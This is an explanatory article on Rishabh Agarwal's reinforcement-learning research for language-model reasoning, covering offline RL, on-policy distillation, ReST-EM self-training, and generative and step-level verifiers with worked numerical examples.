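# Rishabh Agarwal on reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning

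## Who Agarwal is and where he has stated his views

Rishabh Agarwal is a researcher in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and getting a score for the result. Much of his early work concerned agents that play video games. His later work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots, and three claims about them run through his papers and talks:

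- A language model should learn from its own attempts as well as from text that people or other models wrote.
- Extra computation at the moment of answering pays off when a trained judge, a verifier, can pick out the good attempts.
- Reinforcement learning improves predictably as developers spend more computation on it, provided the engineering is sound.

Agarwal earned a computer science degree at IIT Bombay and spent a year in Geoffrey Hinton's team at Google Brain in Toronto. He then completed a doctorate at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, under Aaron Courville and Marc Bellemare. He worked in Montreal for Google Brain and later Google DeepMind, and after that for Meta. Mila's profile page, *Rishabh Agarwal*, still lists him at DeepMind and as an adjunct professor at McGill University. His more recent workshop slides, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal,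 2026), give his job as "Reinforcement Learner" at Periodic Labs, which builds automated physical laboratories and the AI systems that propose experiments for them. Its founders, Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, raised $300 million, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*.

### The basic terms, on one problem

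Of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, 47 are divisible by 3 or by 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but six numbers (15, 30 and so on up to 90) are multiples of both, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. It is easy to get 53 by counting those six twice.

A language model works on this problem one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a *policy*, meaning a rule π that gives a probability π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) to each possible next token yₜ, given the question x and the tokens already written. A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the policy. Suppose a policy always writes "33 + 20 = 53",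 then subtracts the six with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops. On average, three in ten rollouts will end at 47. The *reward* is a rollout's score, here 1 for 47 and 0 for anything else.

There are two common ways to raise that 0.3. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the trainer takes a worked solution from elsewhere and adjusts the model to make every token of it more probable. The trainer does this by minimising −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) over the solution's tokens. SFT uses no reward, and the model doesn't generate any text during training.

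In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own solutions and the trainer maximises the expected reward. The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, changes the model's weights in proportion to (r − b) ∇ log π(y | x), where y is the rollout, r its reward and b a baseline such as the average reward. With b = 0.3, the coefficient (r − b) is +0.7 for a rollout that ends at 47 and −0.3 for one that ends at 53. Solutions that ignore the overlap become less likely, although nobody has shown the model a correct solution. The model must sometimes succeed, because if no rollout ever reached 47, every reward would equal the baseline and the weights would not change.

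*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) makes the usual distinction that SFT is *off-policy* because it approximates a static, external dataset, while RL is *on-policy* because it learns from the model's own generations. But these labels describe where the text came from, not which formula is used to train on it. A trainer can run SFT on correct solutions that the model has just written. RL can also use rollouts from a copy of the model that is several updates old, which makes it off-policy to that degree. *Offline* RL is the most extreme case, where the model learns from a fixed record of past attempts and their rewards and can't make new attempts.

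*Distillation*, in which a student model learns to match a stronger teacher, also comes in both varieties. The student can copy the teacher's finished solutions, or, in *on-policy distillation*, it can write the solution itself while the teacher scores each token. When the student reaches 53 and is about to stop, a good teacher gives most of its probability to a minus sign, which corrects the student at the point where it goes wrong.

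A *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether an attempt is correct. During training on the counting problem, a one-line program that compares the last number with 47 is enough. A user who asks the question doesn't have the correct answer to compare with, so a learned verifier judges the attempts instead. The system samples N rollouts and the verifier picks one, a method called *best-of-N*. This is one form of *test-time compute*, the computation a system uses while answering; longer reasoning is another.

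*Coverage*, also called pass@N, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a single attempt at problem i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ over all problems. The policy above, which is right three times in ten, has a 94% chance of producing the correct answer, 47, at least once in eight attempts.

Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct, limits what a verifier can achieve, and real verifiers can fall far below that limit. A paper listed on Agarwal's Mila page, by Yinlam Chow, Guy Tennenholtz and others, is about training a model for best-of-N, in which a verifier picks one of N sampled answers. Before that training, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, had a coverage of 60.0% over 32 attempts on MATH, a set of competition problems, but its best-of-32 score was 26.8%. For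 about a third of the problems, the verifier chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available. The training raised coverage to 67.0% and the best-of-32 score to 30.8%, which did not close the gap. Agarwal uses "best of N" differently in his 2026 workshop talk, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*. There it means the best answer among the samples, with no fallible verifier involved, so his "best of N" plots show coverage on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong.

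### Before language models

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Agarwal, Dale Schuurmans and Mohammad Norouzi showed that standard off-policy algorithms can learn quite well from a fixed record of experience alone, as long as the dataset is large and diverse. There was good reason to expect them to fail. These algorithms estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after action a in situation s, by moving the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The maximum tends to select an action that the network overrates. An agent that can act will try that action, score badly and correct its estimate, but an agent limited to old records cannot. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Striving for Simplicity*, and Agarwal still prefers simple algorithms.

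Some of his own collaborations showed limits to this optimism. With Aviral Kumar, Dibya Ghosh and Sergey Levine he reported in 2021 that networks trained towards their own earlier estimates, as in the formula above, lose expressive power as the updates accumulate. A later paper with Kumar, Levine and others, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, found that performance does grow with network size given a large and varied dataset, a different network architecture, normalised features and a method that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of only their average, as the standard method does. He later made a similar claim about language models, that scale helps only with the right recipe.

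His later advice appears at first to contradict this. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) object that existing distillation methods typically train the student model on a fixed dataset of output sequences. The student learns to continue text it didn't write, but has to continue its own text when it answers a question.

The two positions can be reconciled because the fixed data differ. An offline RL dataset records rewards for both good and bad moves, so the learner can work out which recorded actions to prefer and may become better than the player who made them. A file of teacher solutions to the counting problem has no rewards and few mistakes, so a student that copies it learns how to continue from a correct start but very little about how to recover from a bad one. New attempts are also easier to make in one setting than the other. A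 language model can retry a maths problem in seconds, while offline RL is most useful where each attempt is slow, dangerous or expensive.

In Agarwal's present job, data is again slow to collect because laboratory experiments take hours. In the 2026 talk, he calls for training systems that can tolerate very stale, off-policy samples. So his preference for data the model generates itself is probably a judgement about tasks where attempts are quick. He also had some earlier experience of the physical sciences. A paper on his Mila page, co-written by Çubuk, used recorded microscope data to train a network that predicts how silicon atoms move across a sheet of graphene under an electron beam. The team then used the predictions to steer a single atom to chosen positions.

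His best-known paper from this period, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), is about how researchers measure progress. He wrote it with Max Schwarzer, Pablo Samuel Castro, Courville and Bellemare, and it won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. RL results vary widely between training runs, even with identical code, because the starting weights and the exploration both involve chance. Researchers nevertheless used to compare algorithms by a single average over a few runs.

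If two algorithms are equally good and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, then with three runs each, their averages will differ by 8 points or more about a third of the time, and one of them will look like an advance. With a hundred runs each, a gap that large would almost never occur.

The paper's test case was Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an agent only 100,000 steps of experience in each game. Agarwal and his co-authors found that conclusions drawn from point estimates alone differed substantially from those drawn from a proper statistical analysis. Few laboratories have the resources for a hundred runs, so they also proposed more reliable reporting methods that work with a handful and released them as an open-source library.

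Agarwal discussed the paper in February 2022 on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, which introduces him as a research scientist at Google Brain in Montreal. According to TWIML AI, the conversation covered the paper's reception, its more surprising results and researchers' incentives to report their own work as the paper recommends. Incentives are the harder part of the problem, because an honest margin of error can turn a publishable improvement into a tie. The paper's standard also applies to Agarwal's later research, but a large RL run on a language model is expensive, and few teams will repeat one just to measure the noise.

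He was also suspicious of headline scores for language models. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, with Arian Hosseini, Alessandro Sordoni, Daniel Toyama and Courville, joined grade-school maths problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. The counting problem might continue: "A school has that many pupils, and each needs two pencils." A model that solves 90% of either kind alone should solve about 81% of the pairs if its errors are independent. Most models did worse on the pairs than their scores on the separate questions implied, and the shortfall was larger for small, cheap and maths-specialised models. He and his co-authors attributed the shortfall to distraction by the additional text and weak reasoning on the second step, and ruled out leaked test questions as the cause.

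*Beyond Tabula Rasa: Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Agarwal, Schwarzer, Castro, Courville and Bellemare, criticized another usual practice in RL research, which was to train each new agent from scratch and discard what earlier agents had learned. The paper proposed starting a new agent from prior computational work, such as a policy that another agent has already learned. This is now the normal way to do RL with language models, since every run begins from a model that somebody has already trained at great expense. Agarwal explains that his own team can now also switch to a stronger model with public weights when one comes out, using it as the base for the team's next runs.

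### Talks on language models

Nearly all of Agarwal's research is joint work. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the main source for his claim about predictable scaling, name him last of nine authors, and the technical report on Google's Gemma 3 models lists him among well over a hundred. His talks are therefore the better guide to what he himself thinks. The main ones on language models are these:

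- **2024:** a presentation at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, of the distillation paper by Agarwal and colleagues.
- **23 March 2025:** a 47-minute talk for the Latent Space podcast, given while he was at Google DeepMind, on ways to train a small model from a large one. Summify's *The Magic of LLM Distillation* (2025) condenses it.
- **2026:** the talk by Agarwal at ICLR's workshop on Scaling Post-Training for LLMs, on the engineering that RL needs in models with more than a trillion parameters.
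- **9 October 2026:** a talk in San Francisco at the Conference on Language Modeling, on the day that COLM (2026) had set aside for workshops.

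## Why learn from the model's own attempts instead of imitation

Agarwal and colleagues base their argument for on-policy distillation on the difference between the text a student model trains on and the text it has to continue when it answers. By the 150th token of an answer, most of the student's input is text it generated itself. They add that an early mistake changes the input to every later prediction, so one error can lead to more.

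Agarwal and his co-authors take the point about accumulating errors from imitation-learning research that predates language models. A network that learns to steer by copying a careful driver sees almost no examples of a car drifting off the road, so it doesn't learn what to do when it drifts. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy, now known as DAgger: let the learner drive, ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into, and retrain the learner on those answers. On-policy distillation does the same for text, with the teacher model as the expert.

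Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each token of leaving the path its teacher would take. Since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, only about 13% of its 200-token answers stay on that path throughout. How much this matters depends on whether the student returns to the path, and how quickly. If it never returns, an average of 114 of the 200 tokens are off the path. With a 10% chance of returning at each token, the average is about 17, and with an immediate return it is 2.

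The argument therefore also assumes that models recover poorly from their own mistakes, which is disputed. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge a 2019 paper by Tianxing He and others that argued the mismatch may not be critical, but they also cite several papers that blame it for poor text. Today's reasoning models clearly do recover. If a model had a 1% chance of making a mistake at each token, only about two in a billion 2,000-token answers would contain no mistakes, yet these models often write far more than 2,000 tokens and still get the answer right.

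Another, more practical reason Agarwal wants self-generated data is that good human data is running short. In April 2025 he co-organised an ICLR workshop. Its announcement, *Self-Improving Foundation Models Without Human Supervision* by Setlur, Kang and colleagues, warns that high-quality internet data isn't growing as fast as models need. The proposed solution was synthetic data "from the same or other models", which includes more than a model's own attempts.

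### What he recommends for distillation

In the Latent Space talk of March 2025, Agarwal compared three ways to train a small model from a large one, each with different drawbacks. According to Summify, matching the teacher's probabilities gives the student the most information, because the student learns how likely every possible next token was, not just which one the teacher picked. But the trainer needs access to those probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and the student still trains on text from a fixed dataset.

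Fine-tuning on the teacher's samples is simpler than on-policy distillation. It requires only ordinary paid access to the teacher, and it works even if the two models divide text into tokens differently. Agarwal suggests starting with this method and using best-of-N to improve the data. On-policy distillation takes more computation during training because the student must keep generating new text. He thinks it may be the better choice for long tasks and for agents, which take many actions, because an early error can affect more of the later steps.

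The trainer must also choose how to measure the gap between student and teacher. Write p_T(c) and p_S(c) for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next token c. The two usual measures are:

- Forward KL divergence: Σ p_T(c) log [p_T(c) / p_S(c)]
- Reverse KL divergence: Σ p_S(c) log [p_S(c) / p_T(c)]

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it rewards a student for covering everything the teacher might write. Reverse KL uses the student's probability instead, which rewards the student for sticking to tokens the teacher gives high probability. The difference matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. In the following example, the teacher divides nearly all its probability between two good tokens, and the student can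 either spread its probability or concentrate it on one of them.

| | Good token A | Good token B | Bad token | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | – | – |
| Student that spreads | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Student that commits | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability across tokens, even though that student writes the bad token a fifth of the time. The student that concentrates its probability has a lower reverse KL, although it has almost stopped using a good token.

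For whole answers, the reverse KL is an average over text that the student writes, E[log p_S(y | x) − log p_T(y | x)], so minimising it is already a form of on-policy training. In *Knowledge Distillation*, a lecture that credits Agarwal's slides, Saley explains that this is difficult because the trainer can't differentiate through sampling and has to use REINFORCE. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by treating the student's text as fixed and comparing the two models token by token, which works with either measure.

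### Generalized knowledge distillation

They called their 2023 method generalized knowledge distillation, or GKD. It starts from a student that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, because the student must write passable text before a teacher can give it useful feedback. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. With probability λ, the student writes answers to a batch of prompts. Otherwise the trainer takes a batch of answers from a fixed dataset.
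2. The teacher reads those answers and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The trainer adjusts the student to reduce the average divergence between the two models' probabilities.

Training is ordinary distillation when λ is 0 and fully on-policy when λ is 1. The experiments used Google's T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, fully on-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did on summarising news, 1.7 times on translating English into German, and 1.9 times on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On summarisation, the smallest student did better when trained on-policy with 5% of the articles and no human summaries than when trained by ordinary distillation with all the articles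 and their summaries.

The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL was clearly best for teaching the student to follow instructions in general, while forward KL did well on GSM8K. Having the student generate its own text on GSM8K multiplied the computation by about 1.8 to 2.2. Agarwal and his co-authors consider the extra computation worthwhile because a widely used model costs far more to run than to fine-tune.

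These results don't isolate accumulating errors as the cause. If accumulating errors explained the whole benefit, on-policy training should help most on long outputs, but the largest gain came on summaries of at most 64 tokens, while the maths solutions could run to 320. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this to be a proper test, but some of the benefit may come simply from giving the teacher a steady supply of new text to score. The models were also weak, with the teacher solving only 27.9% of the GSM8K problems.

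### ReST-EM

GKD needs a better model to act as the teacher. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, asked how far a model can get with only a check on its final answers. Agarwal was one of three joint lead authors. Their method, ReST-EM, repeats a short loop:

1. The current model writes many solutions to each training problem: 32 for MATH, the set of competition problems, and 64 for APPS, a set of programming tasks.
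2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 if not.
3. The trainer keeps up to ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate, and fine-tunes the original model on them.
4. The improved model writes the solutions for the next round.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden data, here good solutions, and fitting a model to the estimate. The loop maximises E[r log π(y | x)], which has the same form as REINFORCE with a baseline of zero, except that the samples come from the model as it was at the start of the round. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong solutions add nothing to this objective.

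On MATH, ReST-EM raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L by 6.34 percentage points and that of the smaller PaLM 2-S by 5.94. Both models gained more than they did from training on human-written solutions. Part of the advantage came from quantity, since the models supplied several solutions per problem and people only one. Singh and colleagues therefore also compared the two sources on about 5,000 problems with one solution each, and training on the model-written solutions still produced higher accuracy.

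Later rounds helped less. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily, but on MATH's test problems most of the gain came in the first round, and on APPS a second round made the model worse. Singh and colleagues suspect that the model overfit to a small set of problems. They also found slightly lower accuracy with 4,000 training problems than with 2,000, which they say may be due to chance variation between runs. Repeating the runs to check was too expensive, a problem Agarwal had also complained about in game-playing research.

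Kumar, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, a Stanford lecture by one of Agarwal's frequent co-authors, describes a further problem with the method. When researchers kept adding self-generated correct solutions to a fixed set of problems, errors on new problems eventually began to rise. A correct solution can contain a pointless or mistaken step that happened to do no harm, and the model learns that step too. Using the wrong attempts as well, to estimate which steps actually help, made training eight times as data-efficient as imitation alone. (Wrong attempts are also useful for training verifiers.)

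### Similar text or correct text

Singh and colleagues guessed that model-written solutions work better than human ones because they are closer to what the student would write anyway. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), with Agarwal as a co-author, tested this in *Shape of Thought*. They had Google's mid-sized Gemma-2-27B write solutions to training problems and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Then they fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, the solutions with wrong answers, or human-written solutions. The table gives the best accuracy that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached on each benchmark.

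| Benchmark | Human solutions | Model solutions, wrong answer | Model solutions, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | none available | 16% | 36% |

Surprisingly, training on model-written solutions with wrong answers worked better than training on correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues explain that many of the wrong solutions contain mostly sound reasoning and a small mistake. Before training, the student model also predicted the model-written text much better, with a loss of 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.86 for the human text.

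But similarity isn't enough. When Chandra and colleagues trained the same model on MATH solutions that were flawed throughout, the starting loss was just as low, at 0.59, but accuracy fell to 8%. On Countdown, where each step must be exact, training on solutions with right answers worked more than twice as well as training on solutions with wrong ones.

Rewriting human solutions in a model's style also raised a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on MATH from 30% to 37%, compared with 34% after training on model-written solutions with correct answers. However, rewriting brought the text only about 3% closer to the student's own by the measure that Chandra and colleagues used, so part of the gain could come from clearer exposition. Every experiment here was supervised fine-tuning, mostly on text from a stronger model. The results are good evidence for choosing training text that resembles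 the student's own, but only indirect evidence for having the student write it.

### Cost and adoption

The best evidence on compute is in *On-Policy Distillation*, which Kevin Lu wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025. It builds on the work of Agarwal and colleagues and on a result from Alibaba's Qwen team. A small model that Qwen had trained to imitate a teacher scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult American maths competition. Starting from that model, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

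Lu obtained a similar result with a Qwen3 model of 8 billion parameters. Imitating 400,000 solutions brought it to 60% on AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then brought it to 70%. Lu estimates that the distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than reaching 70% through further imitation would have. For the imitation figure, Lu extrapolated the training curve to 2 million examples and didn't run the training.

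RL takes more compute than on-policy distillation because it gives a single score for a whole rollout, while a teacher scores every token. In one of Lu's examples, the teacher penalised the phrases that first led the student into the error, but not the wrong final answer, which followed from them. When Lu trained a model with RL and then distilled the result back into the original model, the student needed fewer than 10 steps to reach a level that RL had reached in 70. That comparison leaves out the compute RL had already used to find the behaviour. On-policy distillation is an efficient way to pass on an ability that some model already has.

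Training a model on its own text can also protect what it already knows. Lu fine-tuned a chat model on company documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but cut its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the original model as teacher, brought the instruction-following score back up to 83%, and the company score rose to 41%.

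Other comparisons of fine-tuning and RL also favor RL. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Idan Shenfeld and others, found that RL on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than off-policy training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Tianzhe Chu and others, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Its authors include Dale Schuurmans and Sergey Levine, who worked with Agarwal on offline RL, so it isn't entirely independent of his circle.

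Developers have adopted the method. Google used GKD to train Gemma 2, and on-policy distillation was also part of training Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), distillation was widespread in frontier model training by July 2026. On-policy distillation had not replaced imitation, since developers were still training models to copy teachers' finished answers.

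### Where imitation does better

The best-known result against learning from one's own attempts comes from DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek found that small models fine-tuned on R1's outputs beat a small model trained directly with RL. Imitating 800,000 of R1's examples was enough to bring a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 55.5% on AIME 2024 and a 14-billion-parameter one to 69.7%.

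This is a serious problem for any general claim that models should learn from their own attempts instead of imitating. A weak model rarely solves a hard problem, so RL gives it little to learn from, while a strong teacher can supply a solution every time. The result also weakens the argument about accumulating errors. R1 often makes a mistake, flags it and tries again within one answer, so a student trained to imitate that text gets examples of recovery without making any mistakes itself.

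The remaining argument is about the order in which the methods are used. R1 acquired its reasoning largely through RL on its own attempts, so the small models were imitating reasoning that came from on-policy learning. In the Qwen team's comparison, both RL and on-policy distillation added a lot to a student that had already finished imitating. GKD also starts with a fine-tuned student. There was an early hint of the same limit in Agarwal's own work. In the ReST-EM experiments, the smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from the larger one's correct solutions than from its own. According to the paper's list of contributions, Agarwal was responsible for those distillation tests.

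*Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024), which Agarwal co-wrote, reports that a strong model can gain from training on the solutions of a weaker, cheaper one. A model a third of the size can write roughly three solutions for the price of one. If the strong model solves a hard problem 10% of the time and the weak one 5%, four attempts by the strong model have a 34% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Twelve attempts by the weak model cost about the same and have a 46% chance. Saley notes that, for this to work, the weak model must sometimes succeed and a verifier must remove its failures. So when the budget is fixed, covering more problems can matter more than which model wrote the solutions. This doesn't contradict the case for on-policy training on long tasks, but it means a model's own text is not always the best text to train it on.

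Repeated self-training can also narrow the variety of a model's answers. If one valid approach appears in a tenth of the correct solutions to a problem, a random selection of ten will miss it 35% of the time, and the next round of training will then make it rarer. Singh and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it after their few rounds. The trained model had higher coverage than the original at every number of attempts they tried, although its lead was generally largest with a single attempt. GKD showed a clearer trade-off, because moving from forward to reverse KL made the student's summaries less varied. (Whether RL teaches a model anything it couldn't already do occasionally is a separate dispute.)

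Thinking Machines also reports that a Qwen3 model got worse at following instructions when Lu fine-tuned it on its own unfiltered answers. This happened at every practical learning rate, even though in theory nothing should change, because the model already matches the text on average. Lu explains that each batch differs a little from the model's average behaviour and shifts the model slightly, so the stored answers no longer match what it would write. On-policy distillation avoids this by drawing new samples from the model as it trains and keeping the teacher fixed.

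Fresh samples don't guarantee improvement either. In self-distillation, a version of the method, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher copy sees the solution to the problem, and the student copy writes its answer without seeing it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used such a teacher to train five Qwen3 and OLMo models that reason at length before answering. Accuracy on recent competition problems fell by up to 17% in relative terms, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%.

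Agarwal and colleagues reported good results from self-distillation in 2023, but their teacher, a model of the same size already trained on GSM8K, had no access to the answers. One likely reason for the difference is that a teacher that has the solution has little need to explore or double-check, so it gives low scores to the steps that a student without the solution needs.

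## Verifiers and computation at answer time

Suppose a weak model makes many attempts at the counting problem, whose answer is 47. It gets 47 in 20% of its attempts and the tempting wrong answer, 53, in 30%. The other attempts give many different numbers. Sixteen independent attempts will include at least one 47 about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.97, but a user who doesn't know the answer still has to pick one of the sixteen.

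The simplest way to pick an answer is majority voting, which takes the one that appears most often. In this example, 47 beats 53 in only about 23% of groups of sixteen attempts. With 256 attempts, 47 wins only about 1% of the time, because more attempts make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

In weighted voting, a verifier can change which answer wins because each attempt counts in proportion to the score the verifier gives it. Over many attempts, 47 wins if 0.2 times its average score is larger than 0.3 times the average score of 53. The verifier therefore has to score correct solutions, on average, more than 1.5 times as highly as solutions that make this mistake. Best-of-N is more vulnerable to scoring errors because it keeps only the top-scoring attempt, so a single wrong solution with a very high score can determine the answer.

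### Learning from wrong attempts

ReST-EM and similar self-training methods keep a model's correct solutions and discard the rest. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), with Agarwal as senior author, also used the incorrect ones, to train a verifier. In each of three rounds, the model wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and a program checked them against known answers or software tests. *V-STaR* fine-tuned the solver on the correct solutions. It trained the verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the other. The verifier scored a new solution by the probability it gave to that text.

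The tests used Meta's Llama 2 and Code Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Choosing the best of 64 solutions this way beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in maths and 4 to 12 in programming. The 7-billion-parameter system outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

Accuracy stopped rising at about 16 candidates, though, and beyond 64 the verifier's lead over majority voting began to shrink. A plausible reason is that each extra candidate is another chance for the verifier to give a wrong solution a top score. If that happens to one wrong solution in a hundred, the chance of at least one such error is 15% among 16 wrong solutions and 92% among 256.

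V-STaR's kind of verifier didn't last long. Later in 2024, Agarwal and Hosseini published a better one with other colleagues.

### Judges that write out their reasoning

Earlier verifiers returned a score and nothing else, although the language models inside them could write. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, turned judging into ordinary next-token prediction. Agarwal conceived the project with Aviral Kumar and wrote the first draft. In its simplest form, the verifier reads a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". That did only about as well as a standard classifier. The larger gain came when the verifier wrote out a step-by-step check first. Because a written check can itself contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 checks v₁…v₃₂ and averaged the results:

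score(x, y) = (1/32) Σ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ)

In one test problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. A wrong solution put the price of the pair at $8, and the classifier scored it 0.999. The generative verifier calculated that the pair should cost $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier on checks that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote of its own solutions, keeping only the checks that reached the right verdict. That filter is weak because a guess between yes and no is right half the time. Agarwal therefore implemented a step that showed Gemini a correct reference solution while it wrote each check.

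A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier, choosing among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% for a single attempt to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the same kind of verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. Any decent verifier would produce much of this improvement, because it has several attempts to choose from. The difference between verifiers is smaller. On college mathematics questions, accuracy was 47.6% for a single attempt, 53.0% when a classifier chose the best of 32 attempts, and 56.1% when the generative verifier chose.

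The scores are now out of date, but the idea has held up. By April 2025, *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) described generative verification as a popular approach. *Think-RM* (2025) then reported that judges trained to reason at much greater length beat 2024-style judges on two standard tests of reward models, even when the older judges averaged 16 judgements.

In March 2025, Agarwal advised using best-of-N to improve a teacher's samples, which gives verifiers a second use in preparing training data. In their ICLR slides, also titled *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) warn that wrong solutions from language models "often sound convincing". The slides carry all six authors' names, so the wording may not be Agarwal's.

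### More judging or more attempts

Zhang and colleagues compared methods at an equal number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of judging. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, put both costs into one budget. Two of the three lead authors, Hritik Bansal and Arian Hosseini, had worked on generative verifiers with Agarwal. If a system writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost is proportional to

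C = S(1 + λV)

The trained verifier could write checks twice as long as a solution, so λ, the ratio of check length to solution length, was 2. At that ratio, generating 16 solutions and checking each one 32 times takes as much computation as generating 1,040 solutions without checking them.

On MATH, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as both solver and judge, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best score by 3.8%. The pattern was similar for larger models and for science questions. People who helped develop generative verifiers reported these results, which are a strong objection to using such verifiers routinely.

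Judging solutions with a verifier is worth the extra compute in some cases. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so any compute beyond that has to be used another way. The verifier also helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is less likely to be the most common one. On AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, it nearly doubled voting's score, at 256 times the compute. Voting isn't possible for most programming tasks, because two correct programs rarely match word for word.

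Singhi and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

### Scoring each step

A verifier that scores only finished solutions can't stop a bad attempt early. Process reward models score every step, but traditionally people had to label the steps. Before *Rewarding Progress* (2024), automatic labels had improved on whole-solution verifiers by only 1–2%. In that paper, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, again including Agarwal, asked what a step's score should measure.

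Their answer was progress, meaning the change in the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. They measured that chance by letting a separate model, the prover, finish the solution from before and after the step. The step's full reward was

Q_π(after) + α [Q_μ(after) − Q_μ(before)]

where Q_π is the solver's own chance of success, Q_μ is the prover's and α sets the weight on progress.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the solver's chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20%. If the prover is the same solver with four tries and a perfect check on the answer, its chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step scores 25 points. With 32 tries, the prover's chance rises from 97% to almost 100%, and the same step scores only 3. In the experiments, four tries worked best, and a weaker model sometimes made a better prover than a stronger one.

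Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict progress and used it to guide a search that repeatedly extended the most promising partial solutions. With Gemma models on MATH, the search was over 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions. When they used the verifier's scores as rewards in RL, the model needed five to six times fewer samples to reach a given accuracy.

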